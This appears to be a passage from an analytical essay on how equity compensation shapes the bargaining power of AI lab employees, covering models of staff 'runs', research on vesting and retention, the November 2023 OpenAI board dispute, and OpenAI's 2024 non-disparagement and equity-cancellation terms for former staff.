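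In the invented lab, suppose a $5 million stake would be worth only $2 million to the last person left. The rival's $3 million is between the two figures, so the lab could suffer a run even in normal times if its staff lost confidence in each other. After the board removes the leaders, the stake is worth $1.5 million at most, so leaving pays better whatever colleagues do, and a run becomes probable. Hoffmann and Vladimirov model only departures, but employees who foresee a run also have a reason to make a joint demand that would prevent it.

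Hoffmann and Vladimirov give the real example of Credit Suisse, a bank that lost heavily in 2021 when two clients, Archegos and Greensill Capital, collapsed. Bankers from divisions uninvolved in the losses began to leave, reportedly because "nobody wanted to be the last man standing". They also cite an industry study of more than 10 million workers, in which one resignation from a team was associated with a 9% higher probability of further resignations. That figure may overstate how much one departure causes others, because teammates can also leave separately for the same reason, such as a bad manager.

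Equity helps protect a firm against runs because workers who leave forfeit shares, which increases the stake of those who stay. In Hoffmann and Vladimirov's example, a firm with 100 existing shares promises 50 new ones to each of two workers if they stay. If both stay, each owns 50 of 200 shares, or 25%. If one leaves, the other owns 50 of 150, or 33%. The remaining worker's shares are then worth more as long as the departure reduces the firm's value by less than a quarter.

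This defence is probably weak at a large AI lab. If departing staff forfeited 5% of the company's shares, everyone else's percentage would grow by only about one-twentieth. A stake that had fallen from $5 million to $1.5 million would rise only to about $1.58 million. Even that gain would disappear if the company gave the forfeited shares to replacements.

A company can also stop a run by paying some people differently. Hoffmann and Vladimirov show that if one worker has a guaranteed wage high enough to stay in any circumstances, a colleague paid in equity no longer has to worry about that worker leaving. The invented lab's board could counter the letter the same way. It needs only 41 of the 100 to prefer staying, so that at most 59 can credibly threaten to leave. Paying those 41 slightly more than $1.5 million each in cash would cost about $62 million. To keep them even if the other 59 left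 and the equity became worthless, the board would need to guarantee them about $3 million each, or $123 million. That is little for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but the board would have to identify the right people and win their trust within days.

### What research on vesting has found

The model assumes that employees respond to the equity they would lose by leaving. Economists have tested this, mostly at listed companies. They were interested partly because equity seems a poor way to make ordinary employees work harder. Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2001) gave the example of a new manager at a multibillion-dollar company who creates $1 million of value for shareholders, but whose own options might gain less than a dollar as a result.

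Paul Oyer, an economist at Stanford, proposed another reason for such grants in *Why Do Firms Use Incentives That Have No Incentive Effects?* His theoretical model assumes that changing employees' pay is costly and that outside offers tend to rise when the employer is doing well. Options then gain value around the time rivals start to offer more, so the company doesn't have to renegotiate everyone's pay.

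*Why Do Some Firms Give Stock Options to All Employees?* (Oyer and Schaefer, 2004) used three sources of data on grants to middle managers to compare explanations for broad option plans. It rejected the idea that companies use these plans to increase effort. The data were consistent with retention and with sorting, in which options attract people who are optimistic about the company. Both explanations are plausible at AI labs. Sorting may matter more there, since someone who expects AI to become enormously valuable will accept equity more readily than someone who doubts it.

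Employers' behaviour also suggests that they use options to keep people. *On the Use of Option Grants as a Retention Tool* (2020) finds that companies cut option grants to both executives and ordinary staff when US states adopted a legal doctrine that reduced the risk of employees moving to rivals. This was especially true of companies that did a lot of research and had competitors nearby. When states dropped the doctrine, companies increased grants again. AI labs spend heavily on research and have rivals in the same city, so this finding probably applies to them.

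Oyer's mechanism helps a lab keep employees when the whole industry is booming. If investors value every AI lab more highly, outside offers rise, but so does the value of the equity that an employee would give up by leaving. The mechanism can fail when only one lab gets into trouble, because that lab's equity falls while outside offers stay high, as happens in the invented example when the board removes the leaders.

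*The Option to Quit* (Aldatmaz, Ouimet and Van Wesep, 2018) tracked staff turnover at a large number of workplaces before and after companies made large option grants to a broad group of ordinary employees. In the first three years after a grant, before the options had fully vested, the share of employees leaving each year fell by about two percentage points. At a typical company, that means 18 of every 100 employees leave each year instead of 20. If about half of the employees hold options, departures among holders fall by a fifth.

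The options mostly delayed departures. Turnover rose in the fourth year, when the options had probably vested, and this reversed 87% of the earlier reduction. Turnover also fell only when the stock market had done well since the grant. Aldatmaz and colleagues take this as evidence that the options caused the fall, because employees lose little by forfeiting options that have not gained value.

In *Retention Effects of Employee Stock Options*, Gong, Zhang and Zhou (2026) found the same pattern in data on individual employees. They used vesting dates whose timing was partly random to test whether resignations clustered just after vesting. Option holders' quit rate rose by 88% to 239% shortly after vesting, which implied that people had postponed leaving by three to five months. The rise appeared only in voluntary departures.

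The largest effects come from research on executives. *The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity* (Jochem, Ladika and Sautner, 2018) studied a change in US accounting rules that required companies to record stock options as an expense, including unvested ones from earlier years. To avoid this expense, 723 companies let executives' options vest immediately. Chief executives' options vested 19 months early on average, so a chief executive who left could keep about $800,000 more, roughly a year's equity pay.

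Companies that chose to do this might have differed from others in ways that also affected departures. Jochem and colleagues accounted for this by using the date each company's financial year ended. Companies had set these dates long before the rule existed, and the dates determined whether they had to act in 2005 or could wait until 2006. Departures rose first at companies that acted in 2005 and a year later at those that acted in 2006.

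A one-standard-deviation increase in the share of options that vested early raised the rate of voluntary departures among chief executives from 5% to 21.2%. Among a wider group of top executives, turnover rose from 8.8% to 21.3%. Departures can also strengthen the bargaining position of colleagues who never threaten to leave. Companies that lost executives raised the remaining executives' pay by 11% on average, compared with companies that had accelerated vesting but lost none.

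Unvested equity probably delays departures at AI labs too, since it did so among both executives and ordinary staff. The size of the effect at these labs is much harder to estimate. Jochem and colleagues studied sums of the same order as average stock-based pay at OpenAI, but the executives in their study worked for listed companies and could turn vested options into cash. At a private lab, vesting only changes what an employee keeps after leaving, so resignations may cluster after tender offers rather than after vesting dates.

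Larger stakes could also either increase or reduce the employer's power. An employee with $5 million unvested has far more to lose than the typical option holder in the study by Aldatmaz and colleagues. But someone who has already sold $10 million of shares may care little about another $5 million, and a rival that badly needs researchers may replace whatever they forfeit. None of these studies covers people who are both this rich and this sought after.

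The effect may look less temporary at the labs. Aldatmaz and colleagues could observe a rebound because they followed employees after one large grant, but a lab that makes new grants every year has no single date when its staff become free to leave. Their finding about market conditions is more worrying for the labs, whose valuations rose steeply in 2025 and 2026. If a lab's valuation fell sharply, all its employees would know, and its hold on them would weaken at the same time.

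### Employees as shareholders

Law professor Elizabeth Pollman argues in *Startup Governance* (2020) that the usual theories of company law fit start-ups badly because people hold several roles at once. A founder may be an executive, a director and a shareholder, and an employee may also be an owner. Vertical conflicts arise between those who run the company and those who depend on them, and horizontal conflicts arise between different groups of shareholders. The number of conflicts grows as the company matures and adds investors and staff.

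*Dynamic Views of Startup Governance and Failure* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025), a summary of Pollman's later work, notes that common stockholders can also differ from one another. This complicates the coordination model, in which all 100 employees have identical stakes. In a real lab, an early employee may own $50 million of vested stock, while someone who joined last month has almost none. The early employee has more reason to want the share price restored but can also leave without losing the stock. The new employee may gain little from the leaders' return and still sign because everyone else has.

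Yifat Aran, a law professor at the University of Haifa, argues in *Beyond Covenants Not to Compete* that stock options partly replace non-compete agreements, which forbid employees to join a rival and which California refuses to enforce. Employees of struggling start-ups lose little by leaving, because their options are worth little. Valuable employees of successful private companies are bound as firmly as if they had signed a strong non-compete, until the company goes public or is sold. This argument fits the AI labs well, though regular tender offers and RSUs, which cost nothing to keep after leaving, make leaving easier than Aran describes.

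*Regulating Startup Equity Compensation in the Unicorn Era* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2024) summarises Aran's later work, including cases in which the expiry date on RSUs put pressure on the company. Stripe, a payments company, faced such a deadline in March 2023. It raised $6.5 billion at a lower valuation than in its previous round, converted the RSUs into shares, paid the taxes and let current and former employees sell. At Foursquare, a location-data company, the deadline passed in February 2022, and more than 100 former employees lost their RSUs.

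The two cases suggest that a company is more likely to rescue employees' equity if it still needs those employees. Stripe had many current employees to keep, while the people who lost out at Foursquare had already left, so could not threaten to resign. Stripe was also a much stronger company, and Foursquare may not have been able to raise the money on any terms.

In *Fool's Gold?* (2016), law professor Abraham Cable doubted that employees could judge the value of common stock that ranks below several layers of investors' preferred stock. Cable cited reports of start-ups that sold for hundreds of millions of dollars but whose employees received almost nothing for their shares, because the preferred stock was paid first.

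Cable later took a more favourable view of the system as a whole in *Stock Options of Adhesion*, which compares start-up employees to consumers who accept a company's standard terms without reading them. Many employees neither negotiate nor investigate their option agreements, yet talented people keep joining start-ups and some become very rich. Cable blames tax law for many of the remaining traps, including the short deadline for exercising options after leaving a company.

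Employees at the leading AI labs probably know more about their equity than Cable's typical option holder, because they have seen a cash price in repeated tender offers. That price reflects what a share is worth under the current leadership, but the credibility of a threat to leave depends on what the share would be worth without those leaders. During a crisis, employees have to guess that value, and they are likely to rely on what colleagues and investors tell them. Anyone who can persuade them that their stakes are about to collapse can therefore make a joint threat more likely, whether or not the prediction is right.

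## Did a pending share sale decide the OpenAI board dispute of 2023?

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman while employees were waiting to sell up to $1 billion of equity. Three days later, nearly all of them had threatened to resign, and on the fifth day the board took Altman back. The employees had a lot of money at stake, which may explain their threat, but they also had other reasons to want Altman back, and much of the evidence fits several of these motives equally well.

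The best evidence about the board's side comes from a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, claimed that the company, Altman and others had abandoned its nonprofit mission. Directors and executives testified under oath in 2025 and 2026, and the court released many of their messages. GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 of the documents, called them a partial record selected to support Musk's case. The witnesses were also describing events from at least two years earlier, and some had money or a reputation to protect.

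### Five days in November

Thrive Capital was leading the group of investors that had offered to buy the equity at a valuation of about $86 billion. The Information reported that the group would buy up to $1 billion of stock, and possibly more, from employees and other investors. Shontell (2023) wrote in *The OpenAI saga is far from over* that the offer was due to end at the start of December and that the buyers had not yet wired the money.

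On Friday 17 November, four directors of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI voted to dismiss Altman. They were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the website Quora. They said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". They also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, from the board. Brockman and several senior researchers resigned within hours.

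By Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell equity had told The Information that they no longer expected the sale to happen, or expected a lower price if it did. That night it reported that the sale appeared safe, as staff were working to bring Altman and Brockman back. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, spent the day preparing a new subsidiary that could employ them.

Talks about Altman's return failed on Sunday. The board appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video service Twitch, as interim chief executive, replacing Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, who had held the post since Friday. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, then announced that Altman, Brockman and colleagues would join Microsoft.

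OpenAI's staff responded with a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. Shontell reported more than 500 signatures at 8:39 on Monday morning, San Francisco time. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* reported that 747 of 770 employees had signed by the end of the day. Sutskever signed too, and apologised publicly for his part in the dismissal.

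Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and former Twitter chairman Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers joined him. Plans for the share sale resumed immediately at the same valuation. At the end of the month, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC (2023) that the sale was still going ahead at that valuation.

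### What the staff stood to lose

The pending sale covered only a small part of the employees' wealth. During the crisis, Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, sent Altman and Nadella an estimate of what it would cost to pay staff for their equity. The estimate was $25 billion without Sutskever's equity, or $29 billion with his vested units, according to reporting by The Information quoted in Siegler's *Microsoft's Would-Have-Been $30B "Hackquisition" of OpenAI*.

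$25 billion spread evenly over 770 people is about $32 million each. The real distribution was very uneven, so most employees must have held much less. SemiAnalysis' *Microsoft Swallows OpenAI's Core Team*, written during the dispute, estimated that key employees had profit participation units (PPUs) worth $10 million or more.

The Thrive sale would have brought OpenAI's staff at most about $1.3 million each on average, even if they had been the only sellers. If the sale had failed but OpenAI had survived, employees would have lost a chance to turn about 4% of their paper wealth into cash. If OpenAI had collapsed, they would have lost nearly all of that wealth. Employees who cared only about money would therefore have had good reason to act even without a planned sale.

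The sale did make it clearer what employees stood to lose, though. Because of it, some could expect a known sum within weeks, perhaps enough to buy a house, rather than only a claim on distant profits whose value was a matter of opinion.

It is uncertain how far the units would have fallen in value under new leaders, because Altman returned. Shontell thought the deal was "as good as dead without Altman". Beltran (2023) reported in *OpenAI's investors are trying to bring Altman back* that investors feared their stakes might become worthless if he stayed at Microsoft. But investors who wanted him back had an interest in making the alternative sound dire.

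### What Microsoft promised

Employees wrote in their letter to the board that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone, though this assurance was reportedly only verbal. The clearest public promise about pay came on Tuesday, after 747 people had signed the letter. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said that the company would match the compensation of every OpenAI employee who resigned.

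The signers may have expected such a promise. SemiAnalysis was already predicting that Microsoft would replace their PPUs with its own equity, vesting over several years. Marc Benioff, chief executive of Salesforce, publicly offered on Monday to match the pay of OpenAI researchers who sent him their CVs. But Microsoft had published no terms, so an employee who signed overnight was relying on a rumour or a guess about their equity.

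Microsoft took the cost seriously. GeekWire reports that Nadella confirmed an estimate of roughly $25 billion in a deposition, and describes the sum as enough to match the employees' compensation and unvested equity. In his message, Lightcap described a similar sum as payment for their equity, so it is unclear how Microsoft would have treated units that had already vested. The estimate was nearly twice the $13 billion that Microsoft had committed to OpenAI since 2019.

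Nadella had a defensive reason to hire Altman and Brockman. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud* reports testimony that he wanted to stop them from founding or joining a rival. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he told the jury. In a deposition, he called hiring them "definitely not my preferred thing", but thought it would be worse if OpenAI's staff went to competitors.

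The staff did not want to go to Microsoft either. According to a later press report, they used the letter as a bargaining chip. Even so, many signers may have preferred Microsoft to OpenAI under Shear, which would have made the threat credible. Others may have signed because they expected the board to give in before they had to leave.

### What the investors did

Thrive reportedly put its purchase of employees' shares on hold within hours of Altman's dismissal and suggested it would complete the deal only if he returned. That condition would have made the employees' payout depend on who ran the company. Thrive also led the other investors' efforts to bring Altman back, according to Bloomberg reporting carried by The Irish Times.

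Thrive's decision to wait is weak evidence that it was trying to put pressure on anyone, because an investor who wanted no influence might also have paused. OpenAI had just lost its chief executive, its president and several senior researchers, and the $86 billion valuation was set before they left. The reported condition is stronger evidence, because Thrive could have asked for a lower price instead.

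Shontell wrote that, as she understood it, one of OpenAI's venture capital firms had helped to draft the letter, but she did not name the firm. If so, that help may have made the protest quicker to organise, but it does not explain why 747 employees signed.

Investors also explored legal action to force the board to reverse its decision, and one person at a venture fund said it could come the next day. Their case looked weak. Hetzner (2023) notes in *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco* that investors in the for-profit arm had signed an agreement putting OpenAI's charter ahead of their financial stake. Investors had little formal power over the board, so the employees' threat to leave was much more useful to them than a lawsuit.

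### Did the staff act for the money?

The order of events partly supports the financial explanation. The board dismissed Altman a few weeks before a large payout, the payout came into doubt, the staff revolted, and the payout was safe again as soon as Altman returned. But the revolt began before the first news reports about the sale. Senior researchers resigned on Friday night, and in an email that weekend, Scott described a "whole horde" of employees who had contacted Altman and Brockman to express loyalty and say they would resign.

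Those employees could tell that the sale was at risk without reading it in a newspaper, because they knew it was pending and could guess how the buyers would react. The early resignations are better evidence of loyalty, because people who left on Friday had no public offer from Microsoft and risked their unvested equity. Even they may have expected Altman to start a new company and give them a stake in it.

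A commenter on *What OpenAI told California's Attorney General*, a post on the LessWrong forum, called money "obviously a huge factor" but not the only one. The commenter pointed out that few people are indifferent to losing their job, let alone millions of dollars. The commenter also blamed the board for taking a drastic step and refusing to explain it. This account of mixed motives is plausible, but it is one person's opinion.

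#### A director with billions at stake

Sutskever's conduct is sometimes hard to explain by money alone. He voted to dismiss Altman even though, on Lightcap's figures, his vested units were worth about $4 billion, probably more than the holdings of almost anyone else at OpenAI. In a deposition on 1 October 2025, published as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Musk's lawyer asked whether he had worried that weekend about losing this equity. "I was not concerned," Sutskever replied. His own lawyer blocked questions about how much the equity was worth.

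The vote is weaker evidence than it looks, because Sutskever said in the same deposition that he had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way". If he thought staff would accept a new chief executive, he had little reason to think the vote would cost billions.

Sutskever's change of mind on Monday is more relevant. At the trial in May 2026, he said he had been trying to save OpenAI from the instability that the dismissal had caused. "It was a Hail Mary," he said, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026). The Irish Times adds that employees had pressed him over the weekend to switch sides. Saving the company would also have saved the $4 billion, so the reversal fits either motive, and only his testimony supports the first.

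#### Murati's reasons

Murati's case is a better test of whether people signed the letter out of loyalty to Altman. Sutskever had written a 52-page memo for the three independent directors that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He testified that most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. She still wanted Altman back and signed the letter. Murati testified that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that the board had not followed a process that people could trust, according to courtroom notes by Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026).

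Someone could therefore support Altman's return without trusting him. Murati told the court that the problems with Altman continued afterwards. The letter's signatures show how many employees wanted the board to reverse its decision, or were willing to say so, but not how many admired Altman.

Fear of collapse is also hard to separate from money. If OpenAI had collapsed, its staff would have lost their colleagues, research projects and equity at the same time. An employee who said "I want to save the company" could have wanted to protect any of these, and may not have known which mattered most.

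#### The board's silence

The directors had reasons for dismissing Altman but gave the staff almost none of them. At the trial, Toner described a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. McCauley testified that the board doubted whether it could trust what Altman said (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). In November 2023, employees had only a short public statement and what their managers told them. Nadella could not get a clear explanation either.

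McCauley testified that directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were meanwhile phoning employees to say, "There's been an evil coup." Her account of the calls is second-hand. But even without the calls, the directors had left others to explain their decision.

One meeting probably made the dispute worse. Sutskever testified that executives warned the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied, as Sutskever remembered it, that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. This was a defensible reading of the nonprofit's duties, because its purpose was to make sure that AI benefits humanity, and OpenAI's survival was only a means to that. To employees who heard about it, the remark meant that at least one director might accept the loss of their jobs, their work and all their equity.

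The board's silence could therefore have strengthened every other motive. Employees who trusted the board might have given up some money for a good reason, but they had not heard one. Those who liked Altman had learned nothing that might change their minds, and those who feared a collapse had no sign that the directors had a plan to prevent one.

#### Pressure to sign

Some people signed because their colleagues had. The same LessWrong commenter described employees who did not fully support the letter but felt "overwhelming pressure" to sign it, and guessed they were a minority. People who sign out of fear rarely admit it to someone they don't know well, so the commenter may have underestimated how many there were.

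Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher whom OpenAI later dismissed, is one of the few employees known not to have signed the letter. According to Zvi's summary in *OpenAI #8*, Aschenbrenner agreed with the letter's main demand, that the directors should have resigned, but objected that it did not ask for the new board to be independent. He also noted that there was pressure to sign. That pressure is a reason to doubt that every signature reflected real support, although Aschenbrenner supported the main demand without signing.

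A contributor to the forum discussion *Why did OpenAI employees sign* suggested a self-interested form of the pressure to sign. If Altman returned, anyone who had not signed would be on a short list of people who did not support the boss. The contributor had no inside information, but the incentive was real and grew with each signature. When 500 of the 770 employees had signed, a non-signer was one of 270. By the end of the day, only 23 had not signed.

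The number of signatures is also harder to interpret because people signed the letter so quickly. More than 500 signed within about half a day of Microsoft's announcement, many of them presumably at night. There was no equity offer yet for them to study. They might have acted on convictions formed over the weekend or followed the people they worked with.

### What evidence could separate the explanations?

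The most obvious comparison is between employees with little equity and those with large holdings. If money was the main motive, those with little equity should have been less willing to sign. Other comparisons would help test the remaining explanations.

| Explanation | Expected behaviour of staff with little equity | Other evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting their wealth | Fewer sign, or they sign later | Staff would have accepted Shear if the buyers had guaranteed the sale |
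| Loyalty to Altman | They sign about as often as others | People who worked closely with Altman signed first |
| Fear of collapse | They sign about as often, since they would lose their jobs too | Support would have fallen if senior researchers had agreed to stay |
| Pressure from colleagues | They sign, but mostly after others have | Support in a secret ballot would have been far below 97% |

Only 23 of the 770 employees did not sign, which is some evidence about the first row. Suppose that 200 employees had little equity. Even if all 23 non-signers were in this group, 177 of the 200, or 88%, still signed. Their present wealth therefore can't explain why most of them signed. They may have hoped that their unvested units would become valuable, but loyalty, fear for their jobs and pressure from colleagues would explain it as well.

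The same near-unanimity makes the comparison less useful for everyone else, because differences in equity can't explain much when almost all employees did the same thing. Each person may also have had a different reason. A list of signatures in the order people signed, matched with each person's vested and unvested units, would be more informative. OpenAI has the equity records, but no such analysis appears to be public.

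Support for the employee letter may have varied by team. Nine current employees had written an OpenAI paper on how language models work internally, and an informal count found that only five of them had signed by the time the letter had about 700 signatures. Researchers in that field often work on safety, so they may have had more sympathy for the board. But nine people are too few to show a pattern, some may have signed later, and the count did not record how much equity they held.

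Former employees would be another good test of how much money mattered, because they held units and wanted the sale to go ahead but had no job to lose and no colleagues watching them. If many of them had lobbied for Altman's return, money would look more important. The three who spoke to The Information described only what they expected to happen to the sale.

Private messages between ordinary employees could also show what they discussed before signing. The lawsuit mainly produced messages and testimony from executives and directors, whose financial positions were unusual. Altman had no PPUs, according to Siegler, while Sutskever had billions of dollars' worth.

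On the available evidence, the pending sale probably made the staff angrier and gave investors a way to press them, but it is doubtful that it decided the outcome by itself. The employees' remaining equity was worth much more and was at risk in any case, and they had begun to organise before they had any assurance about the sale or that equity. Thrive could have settled most of the argument by promising to complete the purchase at $86 billion whoever ran OpenAI, but it did not. If the employees' letter had lost most of its support after such a promise, the sale would have been decisive.

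### A legal power that the board could not use

The board kept its right to choose the chief executive throughout the dispute. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that a nonprofit's board can appropriately dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing its mission. Schizer was a paid expert for Musk's side, but the board's authority was not really in dispute. The directors refused to reverse Altman's dismissal for four days and appointed two interim chief executives. On Monday they were still prepared to find out whether the staff would really leave.

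The board gave in because removing Altman no longer served its purpose. Toner testified that Microsoft's involvement "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats" and gave Altman more leverage to demand reinstatement. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that she also said Microsoft's offer to hire everyone "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission.

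That second remark helps explain why a director who could accept OpenAI's destruction did not choose it. If the staff had scattered, their work might at least have slowed down. If they had moved together to Microsoft, they could have continued it with little delay. SemiAnalysis noted that Microsoft already had access to the weights, the numbers that make up a model, of GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. After such a move, the directors would have controlled a nearly empty company, while its former employees built the same technology under a board with no duty to the nonprofit's mission.

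Sutskever testified that over the weekend the directors discussed an alternative, a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He opposed it but recalled that the other directors were much more supportive. The talks ended very quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles, which Sutskever could not identify. One may have been Microsoft's right to approve any merger, which GeekWire reported it had gained through its 2019 investment.

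The board's legal power still gave it some bargaining leverage. Altman could not return unless the directors agreed, and he accepted terms that his allies disliked. D'Angelo kept his seat, Altman did not immediately get one, and Taylor was to oversee an investigation into the dismissal. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, called it "too risky" to let Summers help decide Altman's future, but Altman replied that he would accept it to save the company.

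Microsoft had limited, informal influence over the new board. Unredacted messages in GeekWire's *'Strong, strong no'* show that Scott firmly opposed Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business. According to The American Bazaar, Nadella testified that Microsoft suggested 13 or 14 candidates and that OpenAI initially chose none of the ones Microsoft preferred. When asked what Microsoft could have done if OpenAI ignored its advice, Nadella answered, "None." Microsoft could get its objections heard, but the outgoing directors had to appoint their successors.

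The directors might have done better if they had prepared the decision more openly. They told Murati the night before Altman's removal, and she warned Microsoft only 10 to 15 minutes before he heard the news. Sutskever blamed a rushed process on the board's inexperience. But secrecy also had a purpose. Sutskever had kept the memo from Altman because he believed that Altman, if he learned of the board's discussions, would "find a way to make them disappear". If the directors had first consulted executives, Microsoft and Thrive, Altman would probably have found out and might have stopped the vote. Consulting almost nobody helped them win the vote but left them without support when they needed to enforce it.

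McCauley told the court that OpenAI's structure was meant "to resist pressure from investors". It kept investors from outvoting the directors, but OpenAI also relied on investors to turn its employees' equity into cash. Thrive could hold back its purchase of employees' shares, and Microsoft could offer to hire the employees, even though neither company had a vote on the board.

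## Can a company use equity already earned to keep people silent?

In November 2023, OpenAI's employees got their chief executive back by threatening to leave together. People who left one at a time had much less power, because they still owned equity that they could not sell without the company's help. In *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper (2024) revealed that OpenAI had used this dependence to stop former staff from criticising it. Its exit papers contained a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, and anyone who refused to sign it or later broke it could lose all their vested equity.

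Companies often pay departing staff to promise silence, but OpenAI offered them only equity they had already earned. Employees tended to think of vested equity as theirs, much like salary already paid. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take it back was "egregious and unusual".

### How the exit terms worked

The papers OpenAI employees signed when they joined required anyone who left to sign a "general release" within 60 days or lose their units, including vested ones. A general release is normally a promise not to sue an employer over past events. Current employees had not seen the release they would have to sign, so they did not know that it came with a lifelong ban on criticizing the company.

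The agreement also barred departing employees from acknowledging that it existed, so those who signed could not warn former colleagues or explain their silence.

Employees had little time to decide, or to find a lawyer who understood profit participation units (PPUs). In two cases that Vox reviewed, the documents expired after seven days, although the contract allowed 60. One employee asked for another week, but a company representative insisted on the seven days. Another asked for two more weeks and was told that not signing "could impact your equity".

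OpenAI's power to cancel units came from the incorporation documents of the holding company that managed staff equity. One clause cancelled a former employee's vested units if they did not sign the release in time. Another let OpenAI, at its "sole and absolute discretion", reduce the vested holdings of anyone it dismissed to zero, even if they had signed everything.

OpenAI could also punish people without cancelling their equity. One former employee refused to sign the first agreement and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then sent new documents, dropping the threat to cancel his units but warning that unless he signed, he could not take part in future tender offers or any other sale it arranged "as a private company".

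This would have left him with units that he owned but could not sell. The wording suggests that he could have sold after a stock-market listing, but in early 2024 nobody knew whether OpenAI would ever have one. Someone in that position might hold units worth $1.7 million and think there is a one-in-three chance of a listing, ten years away. If the price stays the same and they discount future money by 10% a year, the units are worth about $220,000 to them today. The ban has reduced the units' value to them by 87%, yet OpenAI could truthfully say that it had taken nothing back. Someone who expected the price to rise quickly would lose less.

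Former staff also worried about forced buybacks. CNBC (2024) reported that earlier documents appeared to let OpenAI buy back anyone's units whenever it chose, for their "fair market value". A forced sale pays the holder something but ends any claim on later growth. OpenAI's headline valuation rose about tenfold between November 2023 and August 2026.

### Did the threat work?

OpenAI initially told Piper that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so over an unsigned agreement. No known case contradicts this. But if a threat persuades nearly everyone to sign, the company has almost nobody to punish, so the lack of cancellations is poor evidence that the threat had no effect.

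Accounts from people who signed are better evidence. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that he signed "for no other reason than to avoid losing my vested equity", according to The Decoder. He had left on good terms, so the agreement also bound people who had no complaint when they signed. Vox reported that most former employees gave in to the pressure.

It is harder to say how much criticism the public missed as a result. Former employees might have kept quiet out of loyalty, or because they wanted their units to rise in value. They had also accepted a separate duty of confidentiality when they joined OpenAI, so even those who refused to sign the exit papers could not reveal everything they knew.

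#### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined OpenAI's governance team in 2022 to forecast AI progress, resigned in April 2024. He told colleagues he had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly" as its systems approached human-level intelligence. He refused to sign the exit papers because he wanted to remain free to criticise the company. His vested equity was worth roughly $1.7 million, according to New York Times reporting carried by the NZ Herald, or about $2 million, according to TIME. Kokotajlo estimated that it made up at least 85% of his family's net worth.

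Piper's first article said he had surrendered this money, but he kept the units because OpenAI promised, after the story came out, not to cancel them. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) more accurately says he "gambled the money". He did not know he would keep it and was prepared to lose all of it.

His refusal also mattered to other former employees because, having never accepted the secrecy clause, he could publicly confirm what he had faced. The arrangement worked only as long as almost everyone signed. According to Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, the provision on vested equity had been in place since 2019, and it lasted only a few days after the press described it.

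### Who approved the terms?

Altman apologised the day after Piper's article. He wrote that the provision should never have been in any document and that he "did not know this was happening". Kwon told staff that the team had noticed the problem about a month earlier, and took the blame for not finding it sooner.

The documents Vox obtained make these statements hard to accept in full. Kwon had signed a separation letter stating that people had to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested units. Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the non-disparagement agreement. The incorporation documents with the cancellation clauses were dated 10 April 2023 and had three signatures, all Altman's.

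Altman may have signed the papers without knowing about these clauses, since chief executives sign many long documents that lawyers have prepared. But OpenAI's staff were still warning people about their equity in the spring of 2024, and one of them described this as doing things "by the book", so at least some of the people who handled departures knew about the threat and treated it as normal policy. When Vox asked how the clauses had got into papers that Altman signed, Kwon apologised for the distress but did not directly answer.

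### What OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI made its concessions in stages. On 23 May 2024, it wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that this message freed a majority of them from the ban on criticism. In June, OpenAI promised equal access to share sales. Altman announced in August that the May changes had also voided OpenAI's right to cancel vested equity, according to the Press Herald (2024).

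| Term | OpenAI's position after the changes | What it left unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Lifelong ban on criticism | No longer in the standard papers; former staff released unless the ban was mutual | How many people have mutual agreements |
| Cancellation of vested units | Never used, and now void | The wording of the revised contracts |
| Exclusion from tender offers | Current and former staff to take part equally | Whether the company can still choose who sells |
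| Forced repurchase at "fair market value" | Withdrawn | Whether OpenAI ever used it |

In a mutual agreement, the company also promises not to criticise the employee. Such terms probably applied mainly to people with enough influence to negotiate them, who may also have known the most. The release from the ban on criticism also did not clearly end the duty to keep the agreement secret. One former employee noticed that he was free to criticise OpenAI but still could not say that he had once been bound. He asked the company for permission to disclose this, received it, and wondered whether others were staying silent for the same reason.

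OpenAI was slowest to give a clear answer about tender offers. When asked in May whether the company had used them against former employees, a spokesperson told Vox that former staff had historically been able to sell "at the same price regardless of where they work". Even if that was true, the bigger problem was that former employees could sell less, and usually months later. In at least two sales, they could sell no more than $2 million each, while current staff could sell $10 million. Fortune also reported past penalties for joining a competitor, which are hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's answer.

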